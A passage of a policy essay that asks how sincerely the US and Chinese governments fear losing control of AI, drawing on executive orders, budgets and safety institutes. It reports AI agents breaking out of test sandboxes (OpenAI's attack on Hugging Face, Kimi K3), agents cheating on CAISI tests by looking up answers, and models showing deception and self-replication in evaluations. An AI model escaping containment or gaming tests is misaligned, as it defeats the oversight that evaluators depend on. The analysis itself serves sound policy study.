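In other disputes, growth did not come first. During the crackdown, the Party accepted heavy losses to bring large technology companies into line, and it nearly destroyed a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, provincial officials reportedly began screening the company's potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed over their passports because they might know state secrets. These restrictions make it harder for DeepSeek to raise money and for its staff to change jobs or travel, but they also protect a Chinese lead, so they partly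 serve development.

Of these conflicts, only the September 2026 argument over slowing down was about AI escaping control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a slower pace, and China's foreign ministry called such talk fearmongering. China put development first, but the choice was easy because Amodei also wanted to keep restrictions on selling chips to China, which gave Beijing reason to reject his proposal whatever it thought of the danger. Amar Ujala reported that Germany's digital ministry also said halting AI development was not a sensible option for Europe, and few people would conclude from this that German officials were hiding their true beliefs.

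Development therefore does not always come first in China. Officials have put the Party's authority and the protection of its secrets ahead of growth when it mattered, but they have not done the same to prevent loss of control of AI. Officials who could stop Ant's listing at the last minute could presumably also delay a model that had broken out of its test environment, so the lack of such a case looks more like a choice than an inability.

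### Growth first, but still afraid?

The Party's doctrine treats security as a condition of development. A disaster caused by AI would ruin the industry and much else, so even an official who cared only about growth would have a reason to prevent one.

Yi Zeng, the scientist who warned the Security Council of human extinction, has argued for safety in terms the Party can accept. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he told a *People's Daily* commentator why safety should be the top priority for AI that surpasses people. In November he gave a softer version in an interview with the state news site Guangming Online (2026). Economists who write about the doctrine, such as Chen Jian and Guo Guanqing in *统筹发展和安全的政治经济学解析* (2023), describe a "dynamic balance" between development and security, but Zeng objects to the idea that AI needs a balance. He says research has proved that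 developers can make a model highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve problems, and that every safety institution China builds is meant to help AI develop steadily. He wants the government to alert companies to hazards as a public service, and countries to tell each other about serious incidents.

If Zeng were right in every case, it would hardly matter which aim came first. He may well be right about training a model to refuse harmful requests. But a company that holds back a finished model for two more months of testing loses that time, however good its methods are. Jie treats mutual support as only one of three possible relations between security and development. Rebecca Arcesati calls the relationship "at once reinforcing and competing" in a commentary published alongside Rogier Creemers's in *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers). The doctrine gives officials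 a much stronger reason to fund safety work that helps industry than to accept safety work that delays it.

Chinese advisers were still arguing for growth in December 2026. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety requirements have not prevented innovation, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026). The comparison may support stronger intervention than he intended, because aviation regulators ground whole fleets when a design looks dangerous.

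Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said in the same report that "development is the main thing" and that fears alone did not justify restrictions. But he made an exception for systems that can change their own goals or go beyond the limits their designers set, which is close to a definition of loss of control. If regulators adopted his exception, they would have to decide whether it covered Kimi K3, the Chinese model that breached a British sandbox in August.

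## What do Washington's changes of course reveal?

Xi has led China for as long as its officials have been warning about AI escaping control. The United States changed presidents in January 2025, and its official language about AI changed within days. In 2026 the new administration brought back some warnings, mostly about cyberattacks. Different people made these decisions for different reasons, so the changes may range from good evidence of what a president believes to almost no evidence at all.

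### What Biden asked of companies

Biden's warning about control is in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The term covers large general-purpose models that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order gives three examples of these tasks: helping amateurs make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

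That wording leaves open who does the evading, since a person could also use a model to hide something from an overseer. The reporting rules suggest that the drafters were thinking of the model itself. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to make developers report their training plans, security and results from red-teaming (deliberately testing a system for flaws) to the government. Until federal guidance on such tests was ready, developers had to include the results of any tests for "self-replication or propagation".

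The rules placed only a light burden on companies. A company that had never tested a model for self-replication had nothing to report, and a company whose model did copy itself had to tell the government but did not have to stop work. Apart from some biological models, the rules at first covered only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time.

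Evasion of control was also a small part of a long order. In his opening paragraph, Biden listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. He told the Energy Department to build tests for nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats, but did not ask for tests of whether a model would deceive its operators. Weapons and cybersecurity each have their own subsection, but evasion of control does not. The order is therefore good evidence that somebody in the White House took the danger seriously enough to write it into a legal duty, but weaker evidence that Biden considered it a high priority.

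### "Global AI dominance"

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled other orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The replacement is about two pages long and contains the word "safe" only where it mentions the title of Biden's order.

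Trump also told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance. If that took time, they were to grant exemptions in the meantime, so a company could escape a duty before the agency formally repealed it. But work that did not conflict with the new aim could continue.

The administration's stated reasons were about the burden on companies. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House complained of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued that December. Someone could agree with both complaints and still think that AI might escape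 human control.

Vice President JD Vance went further at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", which he described as the title of the conference "a couple of years ago" (Bletchley). In the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he also argues that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". This argument is close to reading large AI companies' warnings as positioning.

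The Washington Times (2025) reported Vance's most quoted line, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He added that this didn't mean all concerns about safety should "go out the window", a qualification that Hodges (2025) includes in an admiring commentary, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. Even so, Vance was telling foreign governments that Washington had lost interest in the subject of the summit it had attended fifteen months earlier.

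The United States then declined to sign the Paris summit's closing statement, which China signed. The statement was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, so a government's decision on signing showed little about whether it feared losing control of AI. Britain also refused to sign, and its officials complained that the text did too little about national security.

### What the Action Plan kept

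The administration gave the fullest account of its policy in July, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan opens with a "race to achieve global dominance" and adapts an oil-drilling slogan for data centres, "Build, Baby, Build!" Yet in the introduction the administration also promises to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and in the section on innovation it admits that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", a statement that would have fitted easily into Biden's order.

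The plan's writers explained that engineers often cannot tell why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. They recommended three things:

- a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (understanding how models work), control, and robustness against deliberate attack;
- priority for the same three subjects in the next national plan for AI research;
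- a "hackathon" in which American academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use, and security flaws.

The stated purpose of the research was to use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in defence and other work where lives are at stake. CSET also traces the research to the problem of using unpredictable systems in national security. A general who wants a drone to behave as expected may never have thought about an AI that resists shutdown. The research could help with both problems, so its usefulness to people who fear loss of control doesn't prove that the administration shared their fear.

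The administration asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models "in partnership" with their developers. Its plan listed cyberattacks and weapons as dangers but left out Biden's third example, evasion of human control. The administration did ask officials to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior", but in adversaries' AI systems. It also wanted emergency plans for AI failures that could disrupt critical services.

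A commentator in Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) objected that the White House had noticed how opaque current models are without asking how much worse the problem would become with smarter ones. The criticism is fair because the White House treated unpredictability as an obstacle to the government's full use of AI, but a much more capable system that nobody understood would be dangerous even if the government never used it.

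The deletions the administration sought are also revealing. It told officials to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but raised no similar objection to research on keeping AI under control.

### Whose beliefs does a reversal reveal?

The ease with which the US government dropped the Biden administration's warnings in 2025 is not evidence that they were insincere, because a different administration dropped them. Before taking office, Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order, and he would have done so whether or not Biden's officials were worried about runaway AI. By Bayes' rule, an act that is equally likely in both cases should not change an observer's belief about whether the officials meant their warnings.

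A better argument for insincerity is that Biden relied on an executive order. If his officials were really afraid, they could have pushed harder for a law, which the next president could not have revoked on his first day. But a law needed Congress, and Biden did use the powers he already had. His officials also kept carrying out the order's tasks, and in October 2024 they completed one by issuing *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum on AI and national security whose full title includes "safety" and "trustworthiness". This persistence is modest evidence of sincerity, and Trump's revocation of the order does not weaken it.

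The revocation was much more informative about how long an American commitment lasts. Biden's order lasted just under fifteen months. A Chinese official who believed in 2023 that it was sincere would still have been wrong to expect its reporting duties to be in force in 2025. Trump's own orders could be revoked in the same way. American negotiators who sincerely promise caution now have to persuade their Chinese counterparts that the promise will outlast the next election, and evidence of their own beliefs would not settle that.

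A similar reversal in Beijing would mean something different because Xi would be dropping his own warning. If he abandoned his call for human control, observers would have good reason to doubt that he had ever meant it. For the same reason, Trump's shifts between 2025 and 2026 are better evidence about Trump's sincerity than his first-day revocation is about Biden's.

### One party's worry, or the agencies'?

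Republican involvement is evidence against the explanation that the warnings were sincere but limited to Democrats, although the revocation and Vance's speech fit it. Two of the four senators who asked committees to assess the risks of AGI in May 2024 were Republicans. Marco Rubio, a former Republican senator and frequent critic of China, was one of the three officials who signed the Action Plan, which includes a passage on control.

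Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, judged that many of the plan's provisions, including its investment in interpretability and control, reflected an emerging agreement between the parties. The group lobbies both parties, so it has a reason to find agreement. Still, the provisions it called divisive dealt with other matters, namely withholding money from states with "onerous" AI rules and buying only language models that officials consider "objective". The parties' leaders seem to have disagreed more about whether to place duties on companies than about whether anyone understood the models.

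Another explanation is that specialists in the agencies believed the warnings, but the warnings never became state policy. Some of the specialists' concerns outlasted the Biden administration. Officials drafting a later plan to win the AI race admitted that engineers did not understand the technology. They had little political reason to admit this, so it probably reflects what technical staff believed.

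Biden's order was state policy, binding on federal agencies and on some of the country's most valuable companies, so "never state policy" is too strong. The parts that survived under Trump, research and voluntary testing, required nothing of companies. That is roughly what the subordination reading predicts, although an administration that cared only about reliable weapons would have kept much the same things.

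### The alarm over Mythos

The risk language that returned in 2026 was mainly about hacking. In the spring, Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model was extremely good at finding flaws in existing code, so criminals or hostile states could use it to break into sensitive systems. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the company and the administration first tried to restrict access. Experts soon realised that other developers, some of them Chinese, had similar models or would have them shortly, so the government turned to strengthening its defences.

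On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and defends government networks, would use secret tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could then choose to let the government examine the models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

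This was a real change for an administration that had promised to clear away red tape. But the secret tests measure how well a model can hack, which is only part of the ability it would need to escape control. They don't measure whether it tends to try. A model would therefore count as a covered frontier model because of its hacking skill, whether it was obedient or deceptive.

The two dangers overlap. A model that can break into a bank for a criminal is also better able to break out of a test environment on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they attacked Hugging Face. Someone who feared loss of control would therefore welcome the NSA's tests, but so would someone who feared only Chinese hackers. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service see the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security.

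Klare gives loss of control a larger role. He lists "rogue behavior" by advanced models, which had bypassed limits set by their programmers, among the developments that made the administration rethink. He may be right about what officials were reading, but the causes he describes in detail are Mythos and a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February, Anthropic insisted that the military not use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set such rules, and declared the company a "supply chain risk".

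That quarrel makes a second document harder to interpret. A few days after the June order, Trump issued a national security memorandum to speed up the adoption of AI that also required AI systems used in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Alignment researchers would welcome that phrase, but "controllable" can be read almost as broadly as the Chinese *kekong*. Trump also empowered the government to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies, so the word may partly mean that the Pentagon is in charge rather than Anthropic.

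| | Biden's order, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers it names | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Weapons, cyberattacks, "unforeseen risks" | Mainly cyberattacks |
| On control itself | Developers report any tests for self-replication | Research on interpretability, control and robustness | No task specific to it |
| Demands on developers | Compulsory reports | None; testing in partnership | None; voluntary review before release |
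| Force | Binding until January 2025 | Strategy paper | Binds agencies only |

The administration's most forceful act in June was a mandatory ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". The Congressional Research Service, apparently describing the same episode, writes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

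The ban does well on sacrifice, one of the criteria for a telling act, because it hurt a leading American company during a race with China. It shows that officials meant what they said about cyberattacks, and that an administration opposed to regulation could stop a developer within days if it was frightened enough. But keeping a model away from foreigners does little to help its own operators control it, so the ban is poor evidence that officials were concerned about losing control of AI.

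### Brakes, bad elements and a task force

By September, the Hugging Face attack had shown publicly that AI could escape control, and the heads of leading laboratories were asking for a slower pace. Trump responded by rejecting guardrails, writing that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Later that month, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. At the UN on 22 September, he suggested calling the technology "super intelligence" because "artificial" might make it sound unreal, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), from Hungary. On 29 September, the day he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on AI, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing it.

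On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He had earlier compared the planned body to the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term, though it is much smaller than the comparison suggests. According to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*, its other named members are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office, who all have other jobs.

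Clayton is a corporate lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. He has experience in cybersecurity but none in AI research, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out. He has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role.

Trump gave the force two aims, to keep America in the lead and to "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans". Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relies on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes a more specific charter that includes a review of AI risks and of how the government learns about "breaches, hacks and other incidents". The members may recommend better responses under existing legal powers. "Other incidents" could include a model that resisted shutdown, but the emphasis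 is again on hacking.

"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Journal*. Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét* reports that in a television interview Clayton also rejected halting development. His remark to the *Journal* shows which risk he thinks about first, though it does not deny that AI could escape control. If Trump had wanted only to dismiss the danger, he could have left the job vacant. A body that spends four months writing a report suits a president who wants to look attentive without slowing anyone down, but it also suits one who is unsure what to do.

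Trump came closest to a general warning in Shenzhen on 19 November. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him telling the APEC leaders, "We have to be careful", and adding that AI should be both watched and cherished. The "bad elements", in his account, needed very careful management. In the same speech, he claimed that Americans had "just invented SI", and went on to discuss inflation, exports and trade deals.

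He gained little from mentioning bad elements to an audience of possible customers, which counts slightly in favour of sincerity. But he did not explain what they were. They could have been hackers, job losses or a machine that ignores its operators, so he could have given the same speech without ever having heard of loss of control. He also paired the warning with a vow that nobody would be allowed to "control or stifle" the technology.

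### Does alarm after the event count for more?

Biden's officials wrote about AI evading human control before any system was publicly known to have escaped from a laboratory, while Trump's officials acted on cyberattacks after seeing what Mythos could do. Which is better evidence that officials believed the danger was real depends on what else might have prompted the warning.

A government's warning is stronger evidence of sincerity when it comes before a frightening incident, because the government is under less pressure to give one. After an incident, voters and journalists expect a response, and even a government that sees no real danger will usually provide one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before any incident 40% of governments that believed in a danger would act on it, and 10% of those that did not. An observer who thought it 50% likely that a government believed in the danger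 would raise that estimate to 80% on seeing it act. If an incident raised the shares of governments acting to 90% and 60%, the same act would raise the observer's estimate only to 60%.

But officials can also have strategic motives for warning early. Biden signed his order two days before Harris went to London to offer American policy as a model for the world. It is also easy to worry in general about a danger that nobody has had to deal with yet. Officials who change their minds in response to a particular model are at least reacting to something real.

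They may also have to contradict their earlier statements. An administration that has mocked "hand-wringing about safety" looks foolish if it starts examining models before release. If 60% of governments that believe their warnings would accept that embarrassment, but only 15% of those that don't, the act would again raise the observer's estimate that the government is sincere from 50% to 80%. The June order caused only some of this embarrassment, since Trump made the examination voluntary and presented the order as promoting innovation. The ban on Fable 5 was harder to reconcile with what he had said before.

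There is a good case that the Trump administration's fear of AI-assisted hacking is sincere, and the case is stronger because the fear arrived late. The same case can't be made about loss of control. If the administration was ready to be frightened by that danger, an event like the Hugging Face attack should have prompted a change of policy, but Trump spent the following September speaking against brakes on AI. He might believe the danger is real and still think that slowing down would hand the lead to China, so his response is better evidence of his priorities than of his beliefs about the danger.

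Governments can learn from a stolen database or a hacked power station and do better next time. They might not get another chance after a severe loss of control of AI, so a government that needs such an event to convince it may act too late, even if its concern is sincere.

Clayton's report is due around the start of February 2027. If it deals separately with models that deceive their testers or resist correction, that will be better evidence of concern about losing control of AI than anything Trump said in Shenzhen. A report entirely about hackers would suggest a lack of concern, because the administration will have had half a year since Hugging Face to distinguish the two problems.

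## What do the AI safety institutes and their budgets show?

Clayton's task force has one report to write. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, has the permanent job of testing advanced models for the US government. China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities and research centres, as its equivalent.

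A government that fears losing control of AI needs testers who can tell whether a model is deceiving them, and someone to act on their findings. The US institute, CAISI, has skilled testers, but its budget is small and no one is required to act on its findings. China's CnAISDA had no budget or staff of its own when three researchers examined it in 2025.

### A testing office with no powers

The Biden administration created CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST maintains measurement standards and writes voluntary guidance for companies, so it was well suited to learning how to test AI but poorly placed to stop a company from releasing an AI system. Congress has given the office $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director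 tells lawmakers*.

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their major new models before release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested one model from each company, mainly for skill in biology, hacking and software development. Like the NSA's later tests, these did not measure whether a model would try to escape. The institute's main draft guidance for developers was about misuse.

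The Trump administration nearly gutted the institute but kept it. In February 2025, American news outlets reported that NIST planned to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. The plan threatened the institute more than older parts of NIST because most of the institute's staff were recent hires. The eventual cuts seem to have been smaller. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, was still the institute's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The administration could easily have removed him if it had thought his subject was nonsense.

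In June 2025 the administration renamed the office CAISI. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, officials said that dropping "safety" from the name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. The Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and to help resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Its examples of such risks were much the same as those the Action Plan gave a month later. They did not include loss of control, which few officials would have called demonstrable at the time.

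CAISI has done some work on the subject anyway. In late 2025 it described AI agents cheating on its tests, for example by looking up answers online. In January 2026 it asked the public how to make agents secure, and its list of dangers included agents that pursue the wrong objectives without being attacked. Its best-known report, also from late 2025, compares the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with leading American ones and covers their effect on national security. That report could help American companies win customers as well as protect them.

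Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to write CAISI into law, said at a hearing in January 2026 that the office has had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said at the same hearing that the office should focus on standards, because good standards would help AI spread.

In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI kept testing, but outsiders can no longer learn much from its tests about what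 the government fears.

### Who can hold back a release?

The US government interfered with the release of powerful models in 2026. It used export controls to ban foreign use of Claude Fable 5. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* dates the ban to 12 June. The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

CAISI had only a marginal role in these decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders. A government would have more reason to include CAISI's experts in such decisions if it worried about models deceiving their developers than if it worried mainly about foreigners using American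 models.

Britain's AI Security Institute has influence without legal power. Like CAISI, it cannot block a release, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found others that the companies did not publish. *Transformer*, whose main funder also pays for work on AI safety, argues for a stronger CAISI, but the contrast with Britain does not depend on its opinions.

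Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to abolish. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would provide $20 million a year and order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more authority. It would not require companies to submit their models. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have CAISI oversee licensed auditors of frontier models. Developers would have to hire an auditor but could ignore its advice.

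The White House has so far preferred a voluntary scheme. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes the accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September, which relies on outside audits. Private auditors may therefore do work that a stronger CAISI could have done.

### What the American money is for

Trump's officials have asked for a larger CAISI. Their budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, would raise CAISI's funding to $27 million and add 34 posts for AI work at NIST, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. The same request would cut NIST's overall funding by 54%. Much of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress had added, but excluding those projects, NIST's funding would still fall by about 28%. Its quantum and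 biotechnology work would shrink.

This increase is better evidence of commitment than one made when budgets were growing, because officials had to favour CAISI over other programmes they were cutting. But its stated purposes have little to do with losing control of AI. The administration wants the new money to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "dominance over foreign competitors". About $11 million would go to evaluating the performance, vulnerabilities and national security threats of American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations, to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". Two months after this request, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

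"Vulnerabilities" and "national security threats" could cover a model that resists shutdown. An official who feared such a model might find it easier to get money for dominance than for safety in this administration. The budget therefore doesn't show whether officials have this fear, because the request would be the same either way.

In April 2026 a group in the U.S. House of Representatives asked colleagues to fully fund NIST's AI work, including interpretability and testing, to maintain America's edge. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Obernolte told FedScoop that "the loss of control at OpenAI" underlined the urgency of CAISI's mission. He thought CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that it could use more money, because private companies pay far more to people who can test frontier models.

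Few other American politicians have connected a budget to losing control of AI so directly, and Obernolte belongs to the president's party. Yet the month before, he had withdrawn an amendment that would have raised CAISI's funding to $100 million. He said nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. *Transformer*'s sources gave a different reason, a House rule that capped the sum at $20 million.

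None of the larger sums had reached CAISI by mid-November 2026. Congress had passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 when that fiscal year began, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). In *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*, Neenan (2026) expected the government's temporary funding to run out on 11 December.

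The two chambers also differed widely on NIST's funding. The House bill has $725 million for its research, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is about 14% less than in 2026, excluding one-off projects. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* provides $1.1 billion for the whole agency, well above the administration's request. Neither total determines how much CAISI would get.

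CAISI's most recent full-year appropriation was for fiscal 2026. The congressional instructions, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provide at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its money for the year to about $15 million.

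The government plans to spend far more on using and building AI than on CAISI. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The Pentagon has asked for $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*), about 1,700 times the $27 million request for CAISI.

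The ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because data centres are expensive, while a testing office mostly needs salaries and access to other people's models. CAISI is also not the only federal body working on the problem, since the Action Plan recommended research on control at DARPA and the NSA has its own secret tests. But Obernolte's $100 million would be only about 0.2% of what the Pentagon wants for infrastructure. Tripling or quadrupling a safety budget would make so little difference to total spending on AI that a shortage of money is a weak explanation for keeping it small.

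### China's network

CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, traces its origins through dozens of interviews. A group of well-connected experts had worried about catastrophic risks for years and wanted a Chinese body that could talk to the new institutes in Britain and America. They assembled one from existing institutions, as Canada, France and India have done.

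Tsinghua University is at its centre and supplies its address and telephone number. Other members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. The group's leaders include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. Its main public spokesperson is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

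A network spared Beijing from choosing between institutions that all wanted to lead on AI safety. It also let the government join international discussions without creating an agency that might hinder Chinese developers. One member, a centre under the industry ministry with little background in AI, may be there to represent development interests.

CnAISDA's Chinese name means roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name. The Chinese order matches the Party's doctrine of coordinating development and security.

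In October 2025, the same three researchers assessed the organisation again in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers. It had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. An official from China's economic planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it, but its exact relationship to the state remained unclear. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the organisation was not set up to test whether any model had crossed one.

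CnAISDA does worse than TC260's frameworks on the audience test because its main job was to speak for China abroad. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mostly out of a wish to take part in global discussions, but they also think the experts who built it are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. Both judgments are plausible. Yao and Xue, who had been warning about losing control before the organisation existed, needed official backing, and officials needed people whom foreign scientists would take seriously.

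It is unclear whether CnAISDA has gained money or staff since October 2025. In July 2024 the Party promised oversight systems for AI safety, and some observers expected a domestic testing institute to follow. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still calling for the "swift establishment" of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). This suggests he did not think China already had one.

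### Does the testing happen elsewhere?

Defenders of the Chinese arrangement can reply that the lack of a dedicated budget proves nothing, because the member institutions have the capacity to do the work. CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory all evaluate models. A new central agency would have had to hire their staff or compete with them.

The Shanghai laboratory's work is the best support for this reply. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, written with Concordia AI, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one that crosses a "red line" should have its development or release suspended. The tests covered hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and manipulation. They also covered several abilities and tendencies that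 matter for loss of control, including deception, self-replication and AI research without supervision.

None of the models crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line on self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models crossed it. The laboratory ran its tests with software from the British institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Chinese tests were converging with Western ones in subject and method. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step for China, where researchers had previously done little work on strategic deception, though the field remained much less mature there than in America or Britain.

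The reply therefore shows that China can and does test AI models, despite CnAISDA's missing budget. But the quality of the members' tests varies, and some concern outputs that the government thinks harm China's image. The reply also does not address what happens after a test. The Shanghai laboratory can recommend suspending a model that crosses its red line, but its framework does not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. In 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a sandbox that belonged to the British institute.

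In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance that belongs to CAICT. These closely resembled the pledges that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May. At the July 2025 AI conference in Shanghai, companies repeated the commitments under CnAISDA's name, adding slightly more about frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not take part.

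DeepSeek's absence was awkward because foreigners wanted to hear from it more than from any other Chinese developer. It may have objected to the new wording or seen no point in signing twice. A more serious problem is that, by October 2025, no Chinese company that had signed the Seoul pledges had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The pledges also come from companies, so they are at best indirect evidence of what the state believes. If a ministry punished a company for breaking its pledge, that would be clearer evidence.

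### Trouble talking to each other

CnAISDA exists mainly to talk to foreigners, and the United States, its most important counterpart, has made that harder. In March 2025, a month after the Paris launch, the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with listed bodies or transferring technology to them. The government generally uses the list for organisations it links to foreign militaries.

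The listing does not forbid conversation, but an American researcher who explains to BAAI how to test a model for deception might be sharing technology, and few universities or companies will want to take that risk. Similar lists have caused trouble at academic conferences. In March 2026, Chinese scientific societies boycotted a leading AI conference after it cited a US sanctions list in barring some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*.

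Little contact between CnAISDA and CAISI would therefore be poor evidence that China never wanted any. The listing shows that American officials were willing to give up some contact on AI safety to keep technology from the Chinese military. They might have done so reluctantly, or without thinking about safety at all.

### The two bodies and the money compared

| | CAISI | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Office inside NIST, with no law of its own; a bill passed a House committee in June 2026 | Network of existing institutions with unclear government status (October 2025) |
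| Budget | $10 million for fiscal 2026, about $15 million with a loan | None of its own (October 2025) |
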